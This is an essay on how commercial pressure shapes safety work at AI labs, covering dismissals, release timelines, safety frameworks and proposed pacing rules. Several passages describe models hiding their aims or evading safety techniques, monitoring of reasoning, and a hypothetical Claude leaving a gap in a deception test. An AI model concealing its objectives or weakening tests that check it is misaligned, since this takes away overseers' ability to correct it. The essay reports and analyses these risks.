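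OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that there was a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't disclose the specific violations. It also denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

The three gave different accounts of what the company had told them. Korbak said the head of safety told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that IT never completed her request to remove it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead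 of its near-term corporate interests.

In a joint letter of 8 October, they denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, which had published an article about them on 1 September. The concerns were about whether people could still monitor the model. One way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts, which may reveal a plan to cheat. If a new training technique made a model more capable but its reasoning harder to read, the lab would have to choose between a better product and better oversight. Balesni's job included working with other companies to preserve this kind of monitoring, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

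The only evidence so far of a commercial motive is Balesni's belief and the general fact that OpenAI had interests to protect. The email accusation against Wang has no obvious connection to a product. If Korbak shared something with METR that OpenAI had forbidden him to share, the company could have had an ordinary security reason to dismiss him. If he shared only what the audit needed, his dismissal would look much more like punishment for doing the audit properly. Records of what he sent and what instructions he had would settle most of this, but neither is public.

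Even a justified dismissal can discourage other employees when the company doesn't explain it. An engineer who needs to send METR an awkward test result now knows that OpenAI fired METR's main contact, and that he believes he was fired for communicating with METR. The engineer may wait for written permission or leave the result out. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors much less access. They urged the company to keep its commitment to place independent safety monitors inside the organisation.

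### Papers, grades and budgets

Exits and dismissals are a poor measure of how much safety work a lab does. Leike and Vallone both went to Anthropic, so they should not be counted as losses to the field. Published research is easier to count. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at six American universities and five companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It classed 1,178 of the papers, about 12%, as research on safety or reliability.

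The companies increasingly focused on aligning models and testing them before release. They gave less attention to problems that appear once people are using a product, such as bias, and published little on others, such as persuasive or addictive features. This could still be consistent with the idea that sales favour product safety. Labs may be working on product problems without publishing the results, because a paper showing that a chatbot is addictive would help people suing the company. Alignment research may also be useful for products, since businesses want models that follow instructions.

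Paper counts can't distinguish between these explanations. A small experiment counts the same as a year's work by 20 people, and a lab that stops publishing may be doing as much research as before. The study also ends in March 2025, just after Claude Code appeared, so it can't show how coding revenue has affected safety research since then.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, asks a panel of independent experts to grade the labs on a wider range of evidence, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. In its AI Safety Index of December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall and Google DeepMind got a C. The labs did worst on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI much more capable than today's and is the area furthest from what customers buy. No company got better than a D in that category. But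 the grades depend on what companies disclose and on what the panel thinks a good plan would contain, and they came before OpenAI's reorganisation in 2026.

Spending on safety would be a better measure than papers or grades, because it would show how much a lab diverted from other work. No lab regularly publishes how many people or chips it assigns to long-term safety. The most specific public figure for any lab is still the 1% to 2% reported for Superalignment, which comes from journalists' sources.

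### Safety research that products pay for

The best argument that products help long-term safety is that a small share of a large budget can still pay for a lot. For example, 1% of OpenAI's spending on cloud computing in 2025 would be about $163 million, more than Anthropic raised in its first large funding round. However, experiments on the most capable models also cost more than they once did.

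Researchers also learn from products about failures they wouldn't have thought to look for. A laboratory study with 200 volunteers could easily miss a harmful emotional attachment to a chatbot that affects one user in a thousand. Similarly, criminals find uses for a model that its designers never tried. In its S-1, Anthropic told investors that bad actors had already used AI to find software vulnerabilities, write malware and avoid detection. A lab that serves millions of customers can study such cases and improve its filters.

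Customer reports and usage records are most useful for product safety, because customers complain when a model deletes a file or insults them. They can't report a model that successfully hides its aims, and today's records won't include failures that only a much more capable model could cause. Long-term safety researchers have to create such failures on purpose, for example by training a small model to deceive and then trying to detect the deception. Revenue can pay for the chips they need, but they can't learn from customer reports which experiment to run.

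Anthropic presents itself as evidence that a lab can sell products and still do long-term safety research. It has published such research alongside its commercial models, and researchers who were unhappy at OpenAI have chosen to work there. But its founders set it up with safety as a central purpose, so its example shows that sales don't prevent safety research when a lab's leaders want it, not that sales produce it.

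### AI agents as safety researchers

The agents that labs sell to programmers can now do some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work as alignment researchers. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

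Anthropic improved its models' coding and experimental skills partly to sell the models, which used those skills to find better fixes than experts did. This is strong evidence that products and safety research can advance together. If running another agent costs much less than hiring another researcher, a small safety team could test many more ideas.

These gains, too, came in research whose results a program can score, and on failures that people had already described. A fix that works on a small model may fail on a larger one that is better at recognising when it is being tested.

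Agents are much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of safety proposals, asking them to choose the better one in each. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the model's lead over guessing is uncertain. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

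Anthropic warned investors that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned behaviour "could undermine that work", according to S-1 passages quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

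Suppose Claude writes a test for deception that misses one kind of lie. The next model passes the test, so Anthropic trusts it with more of the safety work, including the design of later tests. The gap could persist through several generations of models, whether Claude left it deliberately or by mistake. The warning counts against treating automated research as a full replacement for safety staff, but it isn't evidence that such a gap has occurred, because a company has legal reasons to list every possible risk before it sells shares.

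People, or models from another company, could check a sample of the work, but automation increases the amount to check. If Claude produced ten times as many safety experiments and Anthropic kept the same number of reviewers, the share they could examine with the same care would fall by 90%. Hiring more reviewers would cost money and slow the work, and few customers would notice the difference.

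## How product schedules affect testing and release

A lab usually finishes training a model weeks or months before customers can use it. The lab has to do most of its safety work on the finished model in that time, while sales staff prepare for the launch and competitors may be preparing their own.

### From finished model to public product

Labs arrange this work differently and some of the stages overlap, but a typical release goes through five.

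| Stage | What the lab does | How a fixed launch date can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Checks whether the model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into computers | Staff run only the quick automated tests, or test an unfinished version |
| Outside testing | Gives independent groups such as METR access to the model | Testers get days instead of weeks |
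| Safeguards | Builds filters, access limits and monitoring for the dangers that the tests revealed | The lab launches with the filters it already has |
| System card | Writes up the tests and the remaining risks | The card comes out late or leaves out detail |
| Release decision | Executives approve, limit or postpone the launch | They decide before the last results arrive |

Early delays leave less time for the later stages, because staff can't design a filter for a danger until tests have revealed it. The main filters are misuse classifiers, smaller models that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Suppose customers send 10 million requests a day, and 1,000 of them ask for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. A classifier that catches 99% of those lets 10 through. If it also blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, that is about 50,000 a day, and some of the customers who sent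 them will complain or leave.

Loosening the classifier might cut wrongful blocks to 5,000 but let 50 dangerous requests through. Retraining it on more examples could improve both numbers but would take time, so a lab with a fixed launch date has to choose between annoying customers and accepting more misuse.

### What a delay costs

Delaying a new model defers only the sales it would have added, because customers keep paying for the existing models while they wait. The cost of a week's delay is therefore much lower than a week's total sales. When Anthropic's run-rate was $65 billion, or $1.25 billion a week, a new model that would raise it by 10% would add $125 million a week. Delaying that model by six weeks would defer $0.75 billion in sales, about 0.6% of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of September.

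Losing customers could cost more than the wait itself. If a competitor launched a better model during those six weeks and 2% of Anthropic's sales moved to it for a year, Anthropic would lose another $1.3 billion. Managers also find this loss harder to predict, because it depends on what competitors release and when.

A delay that pushes back every later model is even more expensive. If Anthropic's run-rate were due to double steadily to $130 billion over the following year, moving the whole rise back by six weeks would reduce that year's revenue by about $7 billion. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since some growth comes from businesses that are only now adopting existing models.

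Launching too early can also cost money. OpenAI's run-rate stopped growing this autumn after customers disliked GPT-6.2, so a few more weeks on the model might have paid for themselves. But companies have a commercial reason to wait mainly when customers would notice the fault.

### Late system cards and shorter tests

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025 but did not publish its system card until 25 February, when it extended the tool to cheaper plans. In the card, OpenAI rated the model a medium risk for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. OpenAI may have finished its tests before the launch, but outsiders could not check them until the card appeared.

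Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which it aimed largely at programmers. The company published no system card, saying GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. California's SB 53 has since made late reporting riskier for large developers by requiring them to publish risk summaries by release day.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one recalled that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of o3 had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

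Automation can make up for only some of the lost testing time. A program can run thousands of scored questions overnight, but an expert trying to get a model to help with an attack needs time to learn how it responds and try different approaches. A danger that took two months to find in GPT-4 would be easy to miss in a week.

Biological tests are among the slowest. In its February 2026 account of changes to its safety framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Labs that release models every few months may therefore never have a finished study of the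 model they are selling.

In 2026, Mark Chen gave OpenAI's shorter release cycles as a reason for merging safety with research, and David Robinson resigned over what he saw as a rush between launches. That November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the two labs' internal debates, reported that many employees no longer believed the labs could safely release their strongest models and that some feared executives would put profit first.

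That is evidence of what employees expect, not of a decision already made. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that cost it money.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

A lab can also make a launch easier by changing the standard a model has to meet. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its protections stricter than the competitor's. Anthropic's framework at the time contained a similar clause.

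The reasoning behind such clauses is that strict safeguards achieve less when criminals can already get most of the help they want from a competitor's unprotected model. But the same reasoning can lower standards across the industry. If one lab relaxes its safeguards, a second may relax its own to match, and a third can then cite both. Customers also prefer models that refuse fewer requests, so each lab has a commercial reason to decide that the condition has been met.

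In May 2025, Anthropic relaxed a security requirement eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "ASL-3" protections. The change came in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the change log in the 2026 edition dates to 14 May. The protections no longer had to stop theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) by employees with access to the systems that process them. Such theft is very hard to prevent, so the old requirement may have been unrealistic. Still, the timing suggests that Anthropic had not met the requirement and found it easier to change than to delay the release.

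### Why Anthropic gave up its pause commitment

From 2023, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the company to have matching safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. If the safeguards fell behind, Anthropic was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that has no such commitment.

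Anthropic said that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, as the biological tests showed, and that the US government had moved slowly on AI safety. A single company also could not put some of the strictest safeguards in place. RAND, a research institute, had described security that could stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and expected that achieving it would require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

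In the policy itself, Anthropic argued more generally that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If one careful lab paused while others continued, it said, the least careful would set the pace, and the lab that had paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive, who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

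Anthropic does not mention revenue among these reasons, and the practical ones are credible. But a pause would also have threatened Anthropic's sales and its place at the frontier by letting competitors catch up, so a company that mainly wanted to protect its revenue could have made the same argument. Every other lab could have made it too, since each can believe that it is more careful than its competitors. The old commitment was also most valuable in the situation Anthropic described, because pausing is easy when no competitor is close.

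The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for models that can dramatically accelerate AI research, a threshold the company has warned investors it may soon meet. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models make a strong case that even attackers backed by a leading state couldn't steal them. Its own, more modest plan is to do ambitious security research, keep records of all critical development work, test alignment and get outside review. It says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about AI this advanced.

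The new policy makes safety reporting less dependent on launches by requiring Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. The report must cover any unreleased model that the company uses for large-scale autonomous research. A schedule tied only to releases would miss models that employees use for months before customers see them. But at the current pace of development, a model could enter and leave service between two reports six months apart.

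Anthropic has revised the policy often, listing three further versions by 26 May 2026, about one a month. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes, and Anthropic's later changes may have made the policy stricter. But a promise in force when a model begins training may be gone by its launch. Such revisions matter beyond Anthropic because, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out, frameworks of this kind became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Under California's SB 53, large developers write their own frameworks and can change them if they publish a justification.

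### Mythos Preview and the November measures

Anthropic has also held models back. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, but didn't put it on general sale. It gave access to a limited group of organisations so they could fix important software before models with similar skills became widely available.

Anthropic gave up some sales by restricting Mythos Preview, though probably fewer than it seems, because the company was short of computing power in 2026 and serving a model to few customers takes few chips. Its employees kept using the model in their own work. Restricting a release can therefore reduce misuse by outsiders without slowing the lab's own research.

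On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei described a broader set of measures in an essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They affect different parts of the company's work:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, which pushed back some launches.
- It delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
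- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.
- It limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Training is delayed by six weeks and the release pause has no fixed length, but some news reports treated the two as a single six-week release delay. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers can still use all the current models.

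Anthropic stopped releases because its classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). This is the clearest recent case of a safeguard delaying a product. Amodei said that Anthropic delayed training to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

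The training delay resembles what the old pause commitment would have required. Anthropic gave up that commitment in February, but in November it still decided that its safeguards were not good enough for the next generation and postponed training until they improved. However, managers now choose when to pause and resume, and outsiders have no written condition to check their choice against.

### Whether waiting cost Anthropic anything

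Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for the sake of its mission. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

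Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites Reuters for an early price of $98.85, after the shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before.

The rise in the share price counts against the prediction that public shareholders would immediately penalise a lab for waiting, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of why the price moved. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic's models had made a breakthrough against encryption, which could have made the company look more valuable. Investors may also have judged that a short delay would cost little, or that it made a damaging accident less likely.

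Moving staff to safety work may set back a lab's products more than delaying a release. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with no end date. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These people would otherwise have been improving the next product. A transfer of that size could affect sales for longer than a six-week delay, though Anthropic hasn't estimated by how much.

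The earlier calculation gives a rough cost for the release pause. At October's annual run-rate of $81 billion, delaying a model that would have added 10% to revenue defers about $156 million in sales a week. A six-week pause would cost about $0.9 billion and a six-month pause about $4 billion, not counting customers who leave. Anthropic could afford either, but the six-month pause would be hard to hide from shareholders.

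### How much time the delays buy

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up almost half of it.

The AI Futures Project estimated a different quantity, how long the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities, and got a much smaller number. The median from its model, reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026), is only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Staff can use the six weeks to find better training methods, so a run that starts in January can begin from a stronger position than one that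 started in November.

If that is right, the delay slows the lab's progress by only three days, so it also loses the lab little ground to competitors. The delay could still be useful, because Anthropic wanted the time to make the weights harder to steal. Better security for a dangerous model would help even if the model arrived on the original date.

Waiting periods on the use of new models should have a larger effect. Lifland estimated how long they would delay AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people.

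| Waiting period | Automated AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

A wait can delay progress by more than its own length because it applies to each new model, and each model helps to build the next. The extra delay is small because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. All these estimates come from one forecasting model with very uncertain inputs, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them. They also assume that labs apply the wait to every model throughout the period.

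### A waiting period that binds every lab

Amodei wants Congress to make the voluntary wait a legal requirement and to set it initially at 60 to 90 days. During that time, nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. He also proposes mandatory risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and evaluators inside every frontier lab who have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

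A lab might ask for such a law because of the cost of delay. A lab that waits alone defers some sales and also risks losing customers to a competitor that didn't wait. If every lab has to wait, each still defers the sales, but none gains customers by being less careful. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Amodei's own reason is that only a legal mandate can ensure that everyone complies. Labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but it has no real enforcement.

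The waiting period would restrict research more directly than sales. A lab that had passed the required tests could sell a new coding agent immediately, but its own researchers would have to wait before using it to improve the next model. Product schedules would then depend mainly on the testing rules and the government's power to block a release. Regulators would also have to stop competitors from buying the model and using it for the same research, and such use would be hard to detect among millions of ordinary programming requests.

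David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition. He argued that large labs can afford the fixed costs of compliance and that the rules would not work for the many small, specialised models that businesses now build. His concern about fixed costs is reasonable. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, they would take about 0.02% of Anthropic's current annualised revenue but 20% of a startup's revenue of $100 million.

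The objection is much stronger against broad testing rules than against the waiting period. A startup that adapts existing models for law firms wouldn't train a significantly more capable frontier model, so the waiting period wouldn't affect it. Lawmakers could also exempt smaller companies from the costlier duties, as California did. But exemptions have a drawback, because safety advocates also worry about smaller models, as VandeHei and Allen note, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their protections.

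According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks said in September that the labs were free to slow down by themselves and that product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline AI companies. Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so officials don't have to predict which models are dangerous.

Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability. Under his proposed law, labs that complied could still be sued, and states could pass stricter rules in most areas. Liability is a weak deterrent against the largest harms because a company can't pay more than it has. If an accident caused $1 trillion of damage, Anthropic's cash and short-term investments would cover about 13% of it. A lawsuit also comes too late when the harm can't be reversed.

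Other critics think the plan is too weak. Lifland supports most of it but believes that keeping the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as putting the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. A 60-day wait that delayed American superintelligence by 126 days would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead, unless China also slowed down or export controls on chips held it back.

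OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different kind of limit, in which developers agree on levels of capability they won't exceed until people can understand and monitor AI better. One measure would be perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but that labs could game it by building a very capable model that scores badly on the chosen measure.

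A cap on research computing would change the balance between products and research most directly. Under the plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), labs would disclose how they use their chips, auditors would check the figures, and a cap would shift computing power away from making models more capable. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a lab's computing power to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year.

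The proposed cap on research computing would deliberately shift chips from research to customers. A lab could earn more in the short run by selling the capacity it could no longer use for research, which might make the cap easier for shareholders to accept than a pause. Amodei prefers to block dangerous training and releases, because developers would then have a reason to make their models safer so that they could proceed. A cap would not give them that incentive, but it would be harder for labs to evade by interpreting test results favourably.
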